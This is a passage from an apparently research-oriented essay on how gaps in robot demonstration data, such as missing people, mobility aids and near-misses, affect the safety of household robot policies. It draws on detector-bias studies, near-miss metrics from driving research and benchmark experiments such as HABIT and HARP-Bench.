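Unlike age or skin tone, a person's body position can change in a second during an episode. A dataset may include many examples of an adult standing but none of the same adult crouching at a low cupboard or lying on the floor after a fall. Any description of coverage therefore needs to report body position separately from personal traits.

The layout of the workspace limits which positions a dataset can contain. In HABIT, a table stands between the person and the robot, so the recordings include many reaches from the front. Someone reaching past the robot from behind would look quite different to a forward-facing camera, because their hand would enter the image first, without a face or shoulders. A hand half hidden by a saucepan is hard to recognize for a similar reason, since only two fingers may be visible.

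Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau distinguish people walking with a walker from people resting on one, and people pushing an empty wheelchair from people pushing someone in it. A robot would need to treat these cases differently because someone resting on a walker may be unable to step back, and someone pushing an occupied wheelchair has another person's feet well out in front of them.

A robot trained to tidy rooms could mistake a cane for clutter if no cane users appear in its demonstrations. Any stick leaning against a table in those recordings would be something to put away, and the policy would have no examples in which moving the stick leaves someone unable to stand up.

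### Two hard cases

Whether a dataset covers children can depend on where the robot's camera is. Suppose a dataset has 300 episodes with children in them and 10,000 filmed from above. Both counts look adequate, but if collectors filmed all the children from across the room, no episode shows a child from above, and from that angle little more than hair and shoulders may be visible.

A person under a blanket is a harder case, because even perfect coverage might not help. A robot might tidy sofas in homes where one heap of blankets in 50 has someone asleep underneath. The demonstrators know which heaps are occupied, so they lift those blankets gently and pull the others off briskly. The dataset matches deployment exactly, so every density ratio is 1, and the demonstrators respond correctly in every episode.

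If occupied and empty heaps look the same to the robot's cameras, a policy that imitates the data perfectly will be gentle with one heap in 50, regardless of whether anyone is there, because behaviour cloning can only match actions to what the cameras recorded. It will pull the blanket briskly off 98% of the sleepers. More recordings of the same kind would not change this, but the demonstrators could be gentle with every heap, or engineers could add a sensor that distinguishes occupied heaps from empty ones, such as a thermal camera.

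### What person detectors miss

Researchers have studied how errors vary between groups of people much more thoroughly for person detectors, networks that mark each person in an image, than for robot policies. Most of the detector research concerns driving. A detector's miss rate is the share of people it fails to mark. A VLA usually has no separate detector, so these miss rates do not carry over to robot arms, but they indicate which people and positions are hard for networks that learn from images.

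*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier findings, which describe older detectors. These detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Their miss rate was 1.19% higher for women than for men, and their precision (the share of detections that are correct) was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in poor light. The difference for children is the most worrying for a household robot, since children are also less likely to keep away from it.

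According to *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), earlier studies consistently found that face detectors tend to do worse on dark-skinned people, but their findings conflict on whether detectors do worse on men or women.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues then studied body position, which earlier research had largely ignored. They ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities, showing about 195,000 pedestrians, and sorted the people by the position of their legs and elbows, the direction they faced and which joints were hidden. The detectors more often missed people whose legs were parallel, whose elbows were straight or who were side-on to the camera, which often means a pedestrian is crossing the road.

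Hidden lower-body joints raised the miss rate the most. At a middling confidence threshold, one detector's miss rate was about 32 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden, but only 4 or 5 points higher when an eye was hidden. For the most accurate detector, a hidden left ankle added about 9 points. Ankles probably matter more than eyes partly because a hidden ankle often means that a car or another person covers much of the body, while an eye is out of view whenever someone faces away. Tables and kitchen counters also hide people's legs, so this result may matter indoors too, although indoor cameras are much closer to people than those on cars.

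The result for elbows suggests that rarity does not explain every disparity. About 75% of the pedestrians in these images had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed these pedestrians more often than those with bent elbows. The percentage describes the test images, and the training images may have differed. Still, people walk with straight arms in most cities, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. A bent arm may give a person a more distinctive outline. If so, adding recordings in proportion to how often each position occurs would not remove the disparity.

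Recent research shows more about the lack of data on wheelchair users than about how often detectors miss them. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau point out that some major driving datasets, including KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, don't distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without, so researchers can't use those labels to compare how often a detector misses each group. On the Montréal recordings, the best of seven detectors scored 49.5% on a standard measure of average precision, even after training on part of the data. That measure also penalises confusing the nine categories, such as a person pushing an empty wheelchair and a person pushing an occupied one, so a detector could find everyone in the car park and still score badly.

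*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) tested whether models for automated vehicles can distinguish powered wheelchairs from manual ones. Every model correctly identified a smaller share of the powered wheelchairs than of the manual ones. However, the test set had only 47 images of powered wheelchairs, against 147 of manual ones, and all the models were tested on the same images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers also removed 75 images taken from the Montréal dataset because they were labelled "powered" although the dataset's own description said that the users propelled themselves.

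*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes data from a setting closer to a care robot's. The collection has more than 17,000 indoor images from places such as hospitals, with labels for wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. Developers could use it to test whether a robot's vision system recognises people using these aids. But it contains no robot actions, so they can't use it to teach a policy how to move around them.

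### Stereotypes in language models

Even without gaps in demonstration data, a robot can treat groups of people differently if it plans with a large language model, which chooses among actions described in words. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested how such models respond to descriptions of people. In one test, they asked how far a robot should stand from a person of a stated kind and compared the probabilities the model gave to "close", "moderate" and "far". Other prompts concerned trust, security risk and who should be rescued first. The descriptions covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

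The models rated people labelled "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people labelled "European" or "able-bodied". In separate tests of harmful instructions, models also approved taking away people's mobility aids. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment assumes that the personal label reaches the prompt, perhaps from a conversation or a vision system.

Korpan (2025), in *Encoding Inequity*, asked GPT-4o to describe itself as a care robot for a person with each of 138 labels, such as "person with dementia". The experiment tested only these written descriptions, not a robot's movements. Sentences averaged about 16.7 words for labels about age or disability, and 18.6 to 18.9 words for those about gender, sexuality, ethnicity or nationality. The wording was also less positive for disability than for age or ethnicity. Korpan suggests that the simpler sentences may reflect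 a paternalistic view of older and disabled people. The evidence for that is modest, because there was only one response per label and a description of dementia care will naturally contain more words about illness.

Both studies change only a word in the prompt, so the difference comes from associations that the language model learned from text. Developers can leave personal labels out of the prompt unless the task needs them, and test the model's decisions with different labels. Recording more demonstrations with wheelchair users would do little to change these associations, and deleting the word "wheelchair" from a prompt wouldn't help a robot arm avoid a wheelchair.

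A VLA could have both problems, because it could pick up stereotypes from the text and images its base model was trained on and have coverage gaps from the demonstrations it learned from later. Testers can look for a stereotype by changing the label in the instruction and keeping the scene the same. They can look for a coverage gap by changing the person in the scene and keeping the instruction the same. A difference in the second test could still come from a stereotype about the person's appearance, so testers would need to add demonstrations that include the people concerned and test again to establish that missing data was the cause.

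## Near-misses and recoveries missing from the data

A dataset can include children, wheelchair users and people lying on the floor without showing the robot about to hurt one of them. Part of the first premise is that the recordings contain few near-misses, moments when harmful contact was close but a correction or luck prevented it. Checking this requires a definition precise enough that two people reviewing the same recordings would reach the same count.

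### Measuring a close call

The simplest measure of a near-miss is minimum distance. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) defines it as the smallest gap between the robot's surface and an obstacle's over a whole run. This measure ignores speed, so it would rate a gripper resting 10 cm from a hand as more dangerous than one moving fast towards it from 30 cm away, when the fast one is more dangerous.

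Time to collision is the gap divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. If a hand is 0.30 m from a gripper and the gap closes at 0.5 m/s, the time to collision is 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6 seconds. *TRACE* (2026), which studies robots that follow people, uses a simpler version called "time-to-human", the distance to the person divided by the robot's own forward speed. This version is undefined when the robot is standing still, even if someone trips and falls towards it.

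Another measure is the correction needed. *HERMES* (2026), a study of traffic conflicts at junctions, describes the version that driving researchers use, which is the smallest deceleration that would avoid a crash. For a gripper moving at speed *v* towards a still hand at distance *d*, with a delay *τ* before braking starts, the deceleration needed is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(d - v\tau)}$$

With no delay, the gripper in the example can stop in time by braking gently, at 0.42 m/s². After a delay of 0.3 seconds, it has covered half the gap and must brake twice as hard, at 0.83 m/s². After 0.5 seconds it must brake at 2.5 m/s², and after 0.6 seconds it has reached the hand. At its slowest, π0.7 takes about three quarters of a second to respond, so the gripper would hit the hand at full speed unless something else stopped the arm.

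The measures work best together, as a few events at the table show. The figures are for the moment before any correction and assume no delay.

| Event | Gap | Time to collision | Braking needed | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm drops a plate in an empty room | – | – | – | Task failure |
| The gripper offers a cup to a waiting hand at 0.05 m/s | 0.02 m | 0.4 s | 0.06 m/s² | Safe but close |
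| The arm moves past someone's shoulder without approaching it | 0.15 m | – | – | Safe but close |
| The gripper heads for a hand at 0.5 m/s and the operator stops it just short | 0.30 m | 0.6 s | 0.42 m/s² | Near-miss |
| The gripper heads for a hand at 0.5 m/s and the operator reacts too late | 0.30 m | 0.6 s | 0.42 m/s² | Collision |

The handover has a shorter time to collision than the near-miss, but at that speed a touch would do no harm. A label that records only task success or failure can't identify near-misses, because an arm can put every plate in the right bin and still almost break someone's finger on the way.

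Some researchers define near-misses by distance alone. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) use the term for simulated clips in which the robot and a person are within 1.5 m of each other and don't touch during the next second or so. They label these clips safe because they use them to test whether models raise false alarms. But by that definition, a person eating dinner beside an idle robot is in a near-miss the entire time. Their results also suggest that people can't reliably identify these clips by eye. An expert who saw three moments from each clip, from several cameras, wrongly predicted a collision in 22.2% of the safe clips. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more than three times as often.

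A near-miss count also depends on its thresholds. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists rules that driving researchers have used. One rule includes any braking harder than 0.4 m/s², while another requires braking of 1.5 m/s² together with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². The same recordings therefore give different totals, and readers could learn very little from a robot dataset that reported "40 near-misses" without its thresholds.

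### When nobody notices

Suppose a saucepan hides a person's hand from the robot's cameras. The person reaches across for the salt, and their hand leaves the gripper's path 0.2 seconds before the gripper sweeps through at full speed. Neither the policy nor the person reacted to the other, so only luck prevented contact, which makes this a near-miss. Time to collision doesn't detect it, because the hand was always on course to clear the path before the gripper arrived. Post-encroachment time does. *HERMES* describes this measure as the interval between one road user leaving a conflict point and another arriving there, which here is 0.2 seconds.

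A definition that required evasive action would leave this event out. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, use such a definition for driving, with a separate category for proximity. In their data, drivers reacted in 723 of 760 near-crashes but in only 45 of 68 crashes, so in about a third of the crashes the driver did not react. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025) warns that if researchers define conflicts only by evasive actions, their counts may not correlate well with crashes. A robot dataset built on that definition would have too few events in which the robot never detected the person, which are probably among the most dangerous. It is safer to count every event that meets the thresholds and to record separately who made the correction, if anyone did.

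### How teleoperation filters out danger

A skilled operator who sees a colleague lean towards the table slows the arm with far more than 0.6 seconds to spare. This is good practice, but it means the recordings contain few late reactions.

When something goes wrong, the operator may end the recording. *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026) describes the rules for trials with a teleoperated humanoid. Before each episode, a second worker confirms that the area is clear. If the robot stumbles or gets an arm into an awkward position, the trial counts as a failure even if the robot recovers, and the operator ends the episode immediately. The recording may therefore stop just as a recovery would begin. The published results also exclude any start that the operator ends within five seconds, on the grounds that it was accidental. These rules suit a controlled trial, but they would leave an emergency stop in the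 first few seconds out of the failure count.

Inspectors can remove many of the near-misses and recoveries that remain in the data. *RoboMIND 2.0* lists faults for inspectors to flag, including abrupt transitions between movements, exaggerated corrections and excessive speed. An operator who snatched the gripper away from a colleague's hand could commit all three at once. The inspectors mark each faulty sequence to be discarded, corrected or collected again.

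Collectors can't ethically replace the missing data by staging real near-misses, which would put volunteers at risk of injury. HABIT instead required the operator to retract the arms whenever a collision seemed imminent.

The effects of these filters multiply, so their combined effect can be large even when no single filter looks drastic. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 episodes would contain a near-miss in deployment. If skilled operators avoid four out of five of these, and early stops and reviewers remove nine out of ten of the rest, the dataset has two near-misses per 100,000 episodes. The density ratio is then 50.

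Some statistics leave out failed episodes too. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) calculates its measures of closeness to people only over episodes in which the robot reached its goal, because failed episodes tend to end early and distort the results. It reports collisions separately, but if a robot almost hits someone and then gets stuck in a corner, the near-miss is missing from both the closeness measures and the collision figures.

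### What datasets do with failed episodes

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* finds that collectors frequently discard failed and near-failed episodes or label them only coarsely. DROID's collectors, for example, marked only whether each attempt succeeded. A swerve away from someone's hand could therefore get the same mark as a dropped cup, or count as a success if the operator then finished the task. Anyone looking for near-misses would have to search every episode, successful or not.

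*AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) keeps episodes in which an operator makes an error, such as dropping an object, but still completes the task, and annotates them with the reason for the error and its time. These episodes make up about 1% of the dataset, or roughly 10,000 out of a million. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) reverses the usual proportions, with 4,545 failed episodes and 657 successful ones across 100 tasks. Other collectors gather recoveries deliberately. For *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), operators take over from recorded failures in a simulator.

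The largest change came in September 2026, when AGIBOT (2026) released 11,430 real-world episodes that include 1,369 failed attempts by trained policies. The tasks include plugging in network cables and unlocking doors. Annotators marked 10,684 stretches in which a person intervened and 26,493 in which something disturbed the robot. A person might intervene because the arm is about to hit someone or because a plug is crooked, and the label types AGIBOT lists don't distinguish the two.

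The gap in task failures is smaller than it was in 2024, because developers have begun to publish them in quantity. Near-misses with people still seem to be missing, since the labels in these datasets concern the task and most recordings come from settings where collectors kept people away from the robot. No one seems to have published a count of near-misses, or of bystanders, in this data.

### Why safe recordings leave the boundary unknown

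Suppose that in 10,000 episodes the gripper never comes within 40 cm of anyone. The minimum safe distance at the gripper's speed might be 35 cm or 5 cm, and the recordings would look the same. They also can't show whether the operators were keeping their distance or the plates happened to be on the other side of the table. A policy doesn't need the exact limit when it has plenty of room. In a narrow kitchen where every route passes within 40 cm of someone, it has to choose between distances that never appear in the data.

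*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that car crashes are so rare that learning from them alone is statistically inefficient. It proposes adding high-risk near-misses to help a driving model distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones more precisely. Robot developers face a similar problem. If a robot collides once in 100,000 episodes, a developer would need around 100 collisions, and therefore around ten million episodes, to estimate that rate to within about 10%. Near-misses happen more often than collisions, so developers can gather data on them faster and without anyone being injured.

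However, simply adding near-misses to the training data could make a policy worse. Suppose a hand is in view for one second before the operator reacts, and the operator then takes 0.4 seconds to pull the arm back. At 50 commands per second, the recording has 50 commands that move the arm towards the hand and 20 that move it away. Behaviour cloning treats all 70 as correct, so the policy learns to approach first and retreat late. If the operator never reacted and the person escaped by luck, the policy learns only to keep approaching.

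Labels help only if they separate the mistake from the correction. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) groups near-failures with irreversible failures and scores every time step in these episodes −1. The model trained on these scores estimates how well an episode is going, and it may still learn which situations tend to end badly. But a developer who used the scores to choose which actions a robot should copy would reject the 20 good commands along with the 50 bad ones. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* recommends recording when a failure began, its cause, the recovery actions and the final outcome. A developer could use these labels to train on the retreat and leave out the approach.

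Unlabelled failures do less harm when the model being trained predicts the consequences of actions. *WorldLine* (2026) trains a video simulator on data that includes failed episodes, some with unintended collisions, without labelling them as failures. The simulator learns what the cameras would show after a given action, which is useful even when the action is bad, whereas a policy trained by cloning the same episodes would learn to perform the bad action.

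### Whether mild corrections are enough

Policies might not need near-misses if the right response simply gets stronger as the gap shrinks, because they could learn the pattern from mild cases and extend it to severe ones. An operator working beside a colleague constantly makes mild corrections, such as slowing a little when the colleague leans in or taking a wider path around an elbow. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) similarly assumes that ordinary traffic interactions, conflicts and collisions lie on one continuous spectrum. Guo and colleagues offer some evidence for continuity. They found that every contributing factor in crashes also occurred in near-crashes, and that the average number of factors was almost the same (2.04 and 2.14).

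The argument is weaker if an emergency requires a different kind of action. With two seconds left, slowing down may be enough. With 0.4 seconds left, the arm may have to reverse or turn aside, and a policy trained only on operators slowing down has no example of either. People's responses to emergencies also differ in kind. Li, Cao and colleagues note that when an obstacle suddenly appears, some drivers brake, some swerve and some freeze. Most public datasets also show too few people to contain many mild corrections around them.

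An experiment could test whether mild corrections are enough. Researchers would train one policy on corrections that all begin with more than a second to spare, and another on the same number of corrections, some of which begin later. A dummy hand could stand in for the person in both sets. They would then move the dummy into each arm's path with between 2 and 0.3 seconds left before contact. Mild corrections are enough if both policies hit the dummy equally often even at the shortest times, but not if the first policy does much worse below one second.

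### What driving research has learned

Driving researchers have counted close calls for decades because crashes are too rare to study easily. They call these counts surrogate safety measures. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute recorded 100 cars in everyday use and counted 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents.

Near-crashes predict crashes to some extent. Using data from the same cars, Guo and colleagues found that each additional near-crash was associated with a 1.23-fold increase in a driver's expected number of crashes. Combining near-crashes with crashes also gave more precise estimates of how much various factors raised the risk, but these estimates were always lower than those from crashes alone. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic, road surface and road curvature, so near-crash counts can't be converted into crash counts at a fixed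 rate.

The ratio also depends on definitions. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes from a later and much larger American study, SHRP 2. That is about 1.6 near-crashes per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-car study. The ratio is probably lower partly because SHRP 2 also counted a crash whenever a tyre left the road.

Cars now log some interventions automatically. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard-braking data existed for 18 times as many road segments as crash data. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after adjusting for road type and other features. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia but only 0.02 in California. If the logarithm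 is natural, a doubling of hard braking went with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The braking data came from a recent month, which may have blurred the relationship in both states. Even so, a method of estimating accident risk from robot near-misses that was calibrated in a warehouse might be badly wrong for a care home.

Converting near-misses into an absolute crash rate is harder still. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most dangerous observed events and extends it to events that nobody has observed. The observations are times to collision, and a crash is a time of zero. In the usual form of the curve, the probability that an encounter with less than 1.5 seconds left becomes a crash is

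$$p = \left(1 + \frac{1.5\,\xi}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here *σ* describes how quickly encounters become rarer as the time shrinks, and *ξ* describes the shape of the curve's tail. Suppose a site has 1,000 such encounters a year and *σ* is 0.3 seconds. The formula predicts about one crash a year with *ξ* = −0.1 and about 17 with *ξ* = 0.1. Both shapes might fit the observed encounters tolerably well. Li, Cao and colleagues say more generally that the method relies on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify. They add that countless encounters with under 1.5 seconds left end safely, and conclude that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking risks but not for measuring their size.

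For robots, even a ranking would be useful, since it could show that an arm has more close calls at breakfast than at dinner, or with one version of its policy than with another. Near-misses may be less useful for anticipating the most serious injuries. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), which rated 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2 by severity, found them informative about moderate and high-severity events but called for more work on extreme crashes. If the same is true of robots, a home's record of near-misses would be a better guide to the risk of bruised hands than to the risk of a rare collision that knocks an old person over and breaks their hip.

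## Evidence that gaps lead to failures

Testing the second premise, that policies behave less reliably where their data is thin, means separating missing data from other causes of failure. If an arm hits someone's hand and its training data contains no hands, the gap might explain the collision. But the arm may also have been too slow to stop, a saucepan may have hidden the hand, or the policy may have been so clumsy that it would eventually have hit something anyway.

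### What a good test needs

The most direct test is to train the same model twice on the same task, with the same number of demonstrations and training steps, but with people in only one set of demonstrations. If the version trained on demonstrations without people hits people more often, the missing data is the likely cause. The number of demonstrations has to match because adding 200 episodes with people to 200 without would double the data, and any improvement might come from the extra demonstrations of picking up plates.

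It also helps to test both versions in an empty room, because working beside a person is harder than working alone, even for a policy that has practised it. People move things and get in the way. Suppose both versions succeed in 80% of trials in an empty room, but beside a person the version trained without people falls to 30% and the version trained with people falls to 60%. About 20 points of the first version's 50-point drop then come from the harder situation, and the other 30 from the missing data.

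Another kind of experiment takes less work because it trains only one policy and changes the test conditions, for example by moving a camera. It shows whether the policy performs worse outside its training data, but not whether more data would have prevented that, since dim light makes a cup harder for any robot to see.

### Training with and without a person

HABIT, the dataset with a person in every episode, allows something close to the direct test on real robots. Its 164 hours cover 60 tasks. In a third of the tasks, the person and the robot do one job together, such as dusting a shelf. In another third, they do separate jobs at the same table, and in the rest, the person directs the robot, often by pointing.

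Song and colleagues tested two VLAs on six of these tasks: π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.6, from NVIDIA. For four of the tasks, the same operator also recorded demonstrations with nobody else at the table. The other two tasks need a partner, so they have no solo version. The team trained versions of each model for 5,000 steps on one set of demonstrations or the other, and the sets averaged 200 episodes each. They then ran each version 20 times per task beside a person.

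In the Waste Sorting task, the robot picks up cans while a person picks up bottles, and both drop them into the same row of bins. Their paths conflict about twice per trial. In the solo training demonstrations, the operator clears the cans with no one else in the workspace. In the HABIT demonstrations, the operator pulls the robot's arms back whenever they are about to hit the person. During the test trials, the person picked up the bottles in an order fixed beforehand, which limited how much they could help or hinder one version of the policy.

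A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every step, followed the person's cues, and did not touch the person or anything they were holding. Training with a person did at least as well as training without one on all four tasks, for both models. The largest gains were in Waste Sorting and in Box Packaging, where the person and the robot pack separate boxes and get in each other's way about three times per trial. Collisions were the main failure in such tasks, and they became much rarer after training with a person. With that training, π0.5 succeeded in 65% of Waste Sorting trials.

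A gap in the data seems to matter most when what is missing changes what the robot should do. In Donut Serving, a person points to one of four donuts, but training with the person made little difference. The written instruction also says which donut to take, so a policy that ignores the person can still do the task. In Food Storage, where the robot picks up a bread roll and then chooses one of four containers, the pointing did help, and π0.5 reached 70%.

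The experiment is strong by the standards of robotics, but the two sets of demonstrations differ in more than whether a person is visible. Only the HABIT set shows an operator retracting the arms, so the improvement should be attributed to the combination of people and good responses to them.

Song and colleagues also tested the opposite gap by running a policy trained only on HABIT, where a person is always present, with nobody at the table. It did somewhat worse at Waste Sorting, and in Food Storage it waited for a pointing gesture. This is harmless, but it is good evidence for the premise because it rules out that the HABIT episodes were just better demonstrations overall. A policy trained on both sets did best on both tasks, with and without a person present. It had the same number of training steps as the others, though it drew on more episodes.

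Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. Before teaching π0.5 the test task, they trained it on up to 100 episodes from each of 41 other HABIT tasks. With this extra training, 50 demonstrations of Waste Sorting worked as well as 200 without it. In Shelf Cleaning, π0.5 never got above 45% without the extra training, but reached 60% with it after only 100 demonstrations. The policy might have learned something general about working beside people, or it may mostly have been getting used to the arms, since no public version of π0.5 had been trained for this two-armed robot and much of the improvement came from fewer dropped and missed objects. Training a second copy on the same number of solo episodes instead would show which.

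### Unfamiliar clothes and bodies

The main HABIT comparison removes people from the training data altogether. A care home's robot is more likely to have been trained on data that includes some people but no wheelchair users, and its policy might still handle wheelchair users well. Song and colleagues' tests of clothing and body shape are more relevant to this case.

For the clothing test, the person from the training demonstrations wore two colours new to the policy. For the body-shape test, two new people replaced that person. The three people were slim (162 cm and 57 kg), athletic (180 cm and 77 kg) and heavier (170 cm and 120 kg). The athletic person appeared in the training demonstrations for five of the six tasks, and the slim person appeared in the demonstrations for the sixth. The team also hung a nature scene behind the workspace and, separately, had two people share the table. The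 results below are for π0.5.

| What changed | Tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing colour | All six | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| Body shape | All six | 75.8% | 64.2% |
| Background | Waste Sorting | 65% | 65% |
| Background | Food Storage | 70% | 65% |
| Two people instead of one | Waste Sorting | 65% | 65% |

Over six tasks with 20 trials each, successes fell from 91 to 78 when the person's clothing changed and to 77 when their body shape changed. These drops are modest and could partly be chance. Most of the extra failures were ordinary ones such as slipped grasps. A pink shirt can make a robot worse at picking up a bowl because the person takes up part of the front camera's image, and a change anywhere in the image can alter a network's output.

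The policies' ability to give way to people remained largely stable. In the tasks with separate jobs, a policy trained with one athletic person also gave way to someone 18 cm shorter and to someone 43 kg heavier. This counts against the strongest version of the coverage argument, that a robot endangers anyone who doesn't resemble the people in its data. However, the robots misread pointing gestures more often when the person had an unfamiliar build.

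All three people were adults standing on the far side of the same table, so the result may not extend to a child reaching up over the edge or to someone reaching up from a wheelchair. The test with two people is limited evidence of what happens further from the data, since each HABIT episode has only one person. The arms avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts, and both collisions happened when the two people moved at once.

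### When practice with people is not enough

HARP-Bench, a simulated benchmark with animated people, gives a less favourable picture. Zhou and colleagues built 37 tasks in which a person affects the robot's work in one of four ways:

- **Cueing:** the person's actions indicate what the robot should do, as when they carry a plate towards a closed microwave.
- **Contribution:** the person does part of the job.
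- **Interruption:** the person picks up an object the robot is about to grasp, and the robot has to wait for it.
- **Co-presence:** the person does something unrelated nearby.

Zhou and colleagues trained four policies on 300 demonstrations of each task and tested each policy 100 times per task. Two of the policies are VLAs: π0, which is older than π0.5, and the much smaller SmolVLA. The other two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, are imitation-learning methods without a vision-language model. For comparison, the team wrote two conventional planning programs, or "experts", that receive the exact position of every object. One also receives the person's position and current activity.

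| Controller | Success | Episodes with a collision | Time within 10 cm of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with information about the person | 0.99 | 0% | 5.7% |
| Expert without it | 0.48 | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| π0 | 0.19 | 20.7% | 8.8% |
| ACT | 0.10 | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.09 | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.06 | 21.4% | 9.3% |

A lack of people in the task demonstrations can't explain these low scores, because every demonstration included a person behaving in the relevant way. The second expert did not learn from demonstrations. It hit the person in three out of ten episodes because it had no information about where the person was.

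π0 succeeded about twice as often as ACT and also hit the person about twice as often. ACT may be safer partly because it gets less done, since an arm that never reaches the bowl can't hit a hand that is holding it. Developers who choose between policies by success rate could therefore pick the more dangerous one, even though Zhou and colleagues count any episode with a collision as a failure.

The researchers trained ACT separately on each of 25 tasks, once on 300 demonstrations that included a person and once on 300 that didn't. They tested both versions with and without a person present, to separate the effect of missing data from any added difficulty caused by the person's presence.

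| Demonstrations | Success without a person | Success with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Without a person | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| With a person | 0.41 | 0.15 |

A person's presence lowered the first version's performance by 32 points and the second's by 26. Missing demonstrations therefore account for only about 6 of the 32 points, and the rest of the drop remains even after practice. A larger or better set of demonstrations might recover more. The gain was largest when the person contributed to the job (from 0.10 to 0.18) and smallest when they interrupted it (from 0.05 to 0.08).

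Trials on a real xArm, a commercial robot arm, had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues trained ACT on simulated demonstrations of putting objects in a bin, then ran 30 trials in each setting. The version trained without a person succeeded in 40% of trials when working alone and 13% when a person helped fill the bin. The version trained with a person succeeded in 33% of trials when a person helped. Neither version succeeded in any trial where the person interrupted. The setup couldn't measure the distance between person and robot precisely, so these trials test usefulness more than safety.

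The types of failure also limit how much coverage can explain. In simulation, 60% to 66% of the learned policies' failures were in manipulation or recovery, such as fumbling an object or not resuming after the person had moved something, while 22% to 27% were collisions. If every π0 episode with a collision had succeeded, π0's success rate would have risen from 0.19 to only about 0.40. To make this robot work well, a developer would have to improve its basic skill before addressing who appears in the data.

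But "manipulation or recovery" is a broad category, and the person probably did cause some of these failures. π0 stacked three bowls in 93% of episodes when the person was doing something unrelated. Its success rate fell to 32% when the person picked up a bowl to inspect it, and to 2% when the person stacked one of the bowls. The policy could stack bowls but couldn't adjust when someone changed the state of the task, although its training included 300 demonstrations of each version.

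HABIT and HARP-Bench report effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Much of the difference may come from how well the policies could do the tasks. With 200 demonstrations and extensive pretraining, π0.5 could do the HABIT tasks fairly reliably, so hitting the person was one of the main ways it could still fail. ACT, by contrast, failed most of the HARP-Bench tasks even with no person present. If this explanation is right, gaps in the coverage of people will account for a growing share of the remaining failures as policies get better at the tasks themselves.

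### Moved objects, cameras and lights

Far more experiments have tested changes in the scene than changes in the people. Most use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which many policies now score above 95%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered one thing at a time: the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of the objects. *DIVA* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which policies train only on the original demonstrations and then attempt 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, once each.

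Success rates often fell sharply. π0's dropped from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% when the camera was moved and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Changes in lighting did much less damage to policies that also use a wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three such policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks, so the wrist camera alone provided much of the information they needed.

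The results for object layout are the most relevant to people's safety. Several policies coped well when Fei and colleagues added irrelevant objects to the scene, but success fell sharply when they moved the object the robot had to pick up. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised positions. In another test, when the instruction changed from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the policies tended to go for the soup anyway, and their success fell almost to zero. An arm that reaches for an object's old position only fails its task in a simulator, but at a shared table it could hit someone's forearm.

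These experiments support the premise that policies get worse outside their training data, but later work with the same benchmark complicates it. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses a policy's actions in a frame of reference that depends on the current camera images, so that similar grasps correspond to similar commands even when the viewpoint or the arm's pose changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) trains a policy that also predicts what will happen next, and puts more weight on the parts of the prediction that respond to the robot's actions. The table compares both with two policies that Fei and colleagues tested, including OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used open VLA.

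| Policy | Camera moved | New starting pose | Lighting changed | Objects rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Fei and colleagues) | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues) | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 69.7% | 66.0% | 98.3% | 82.1% |
| *ΔWAM* | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 58.4% |

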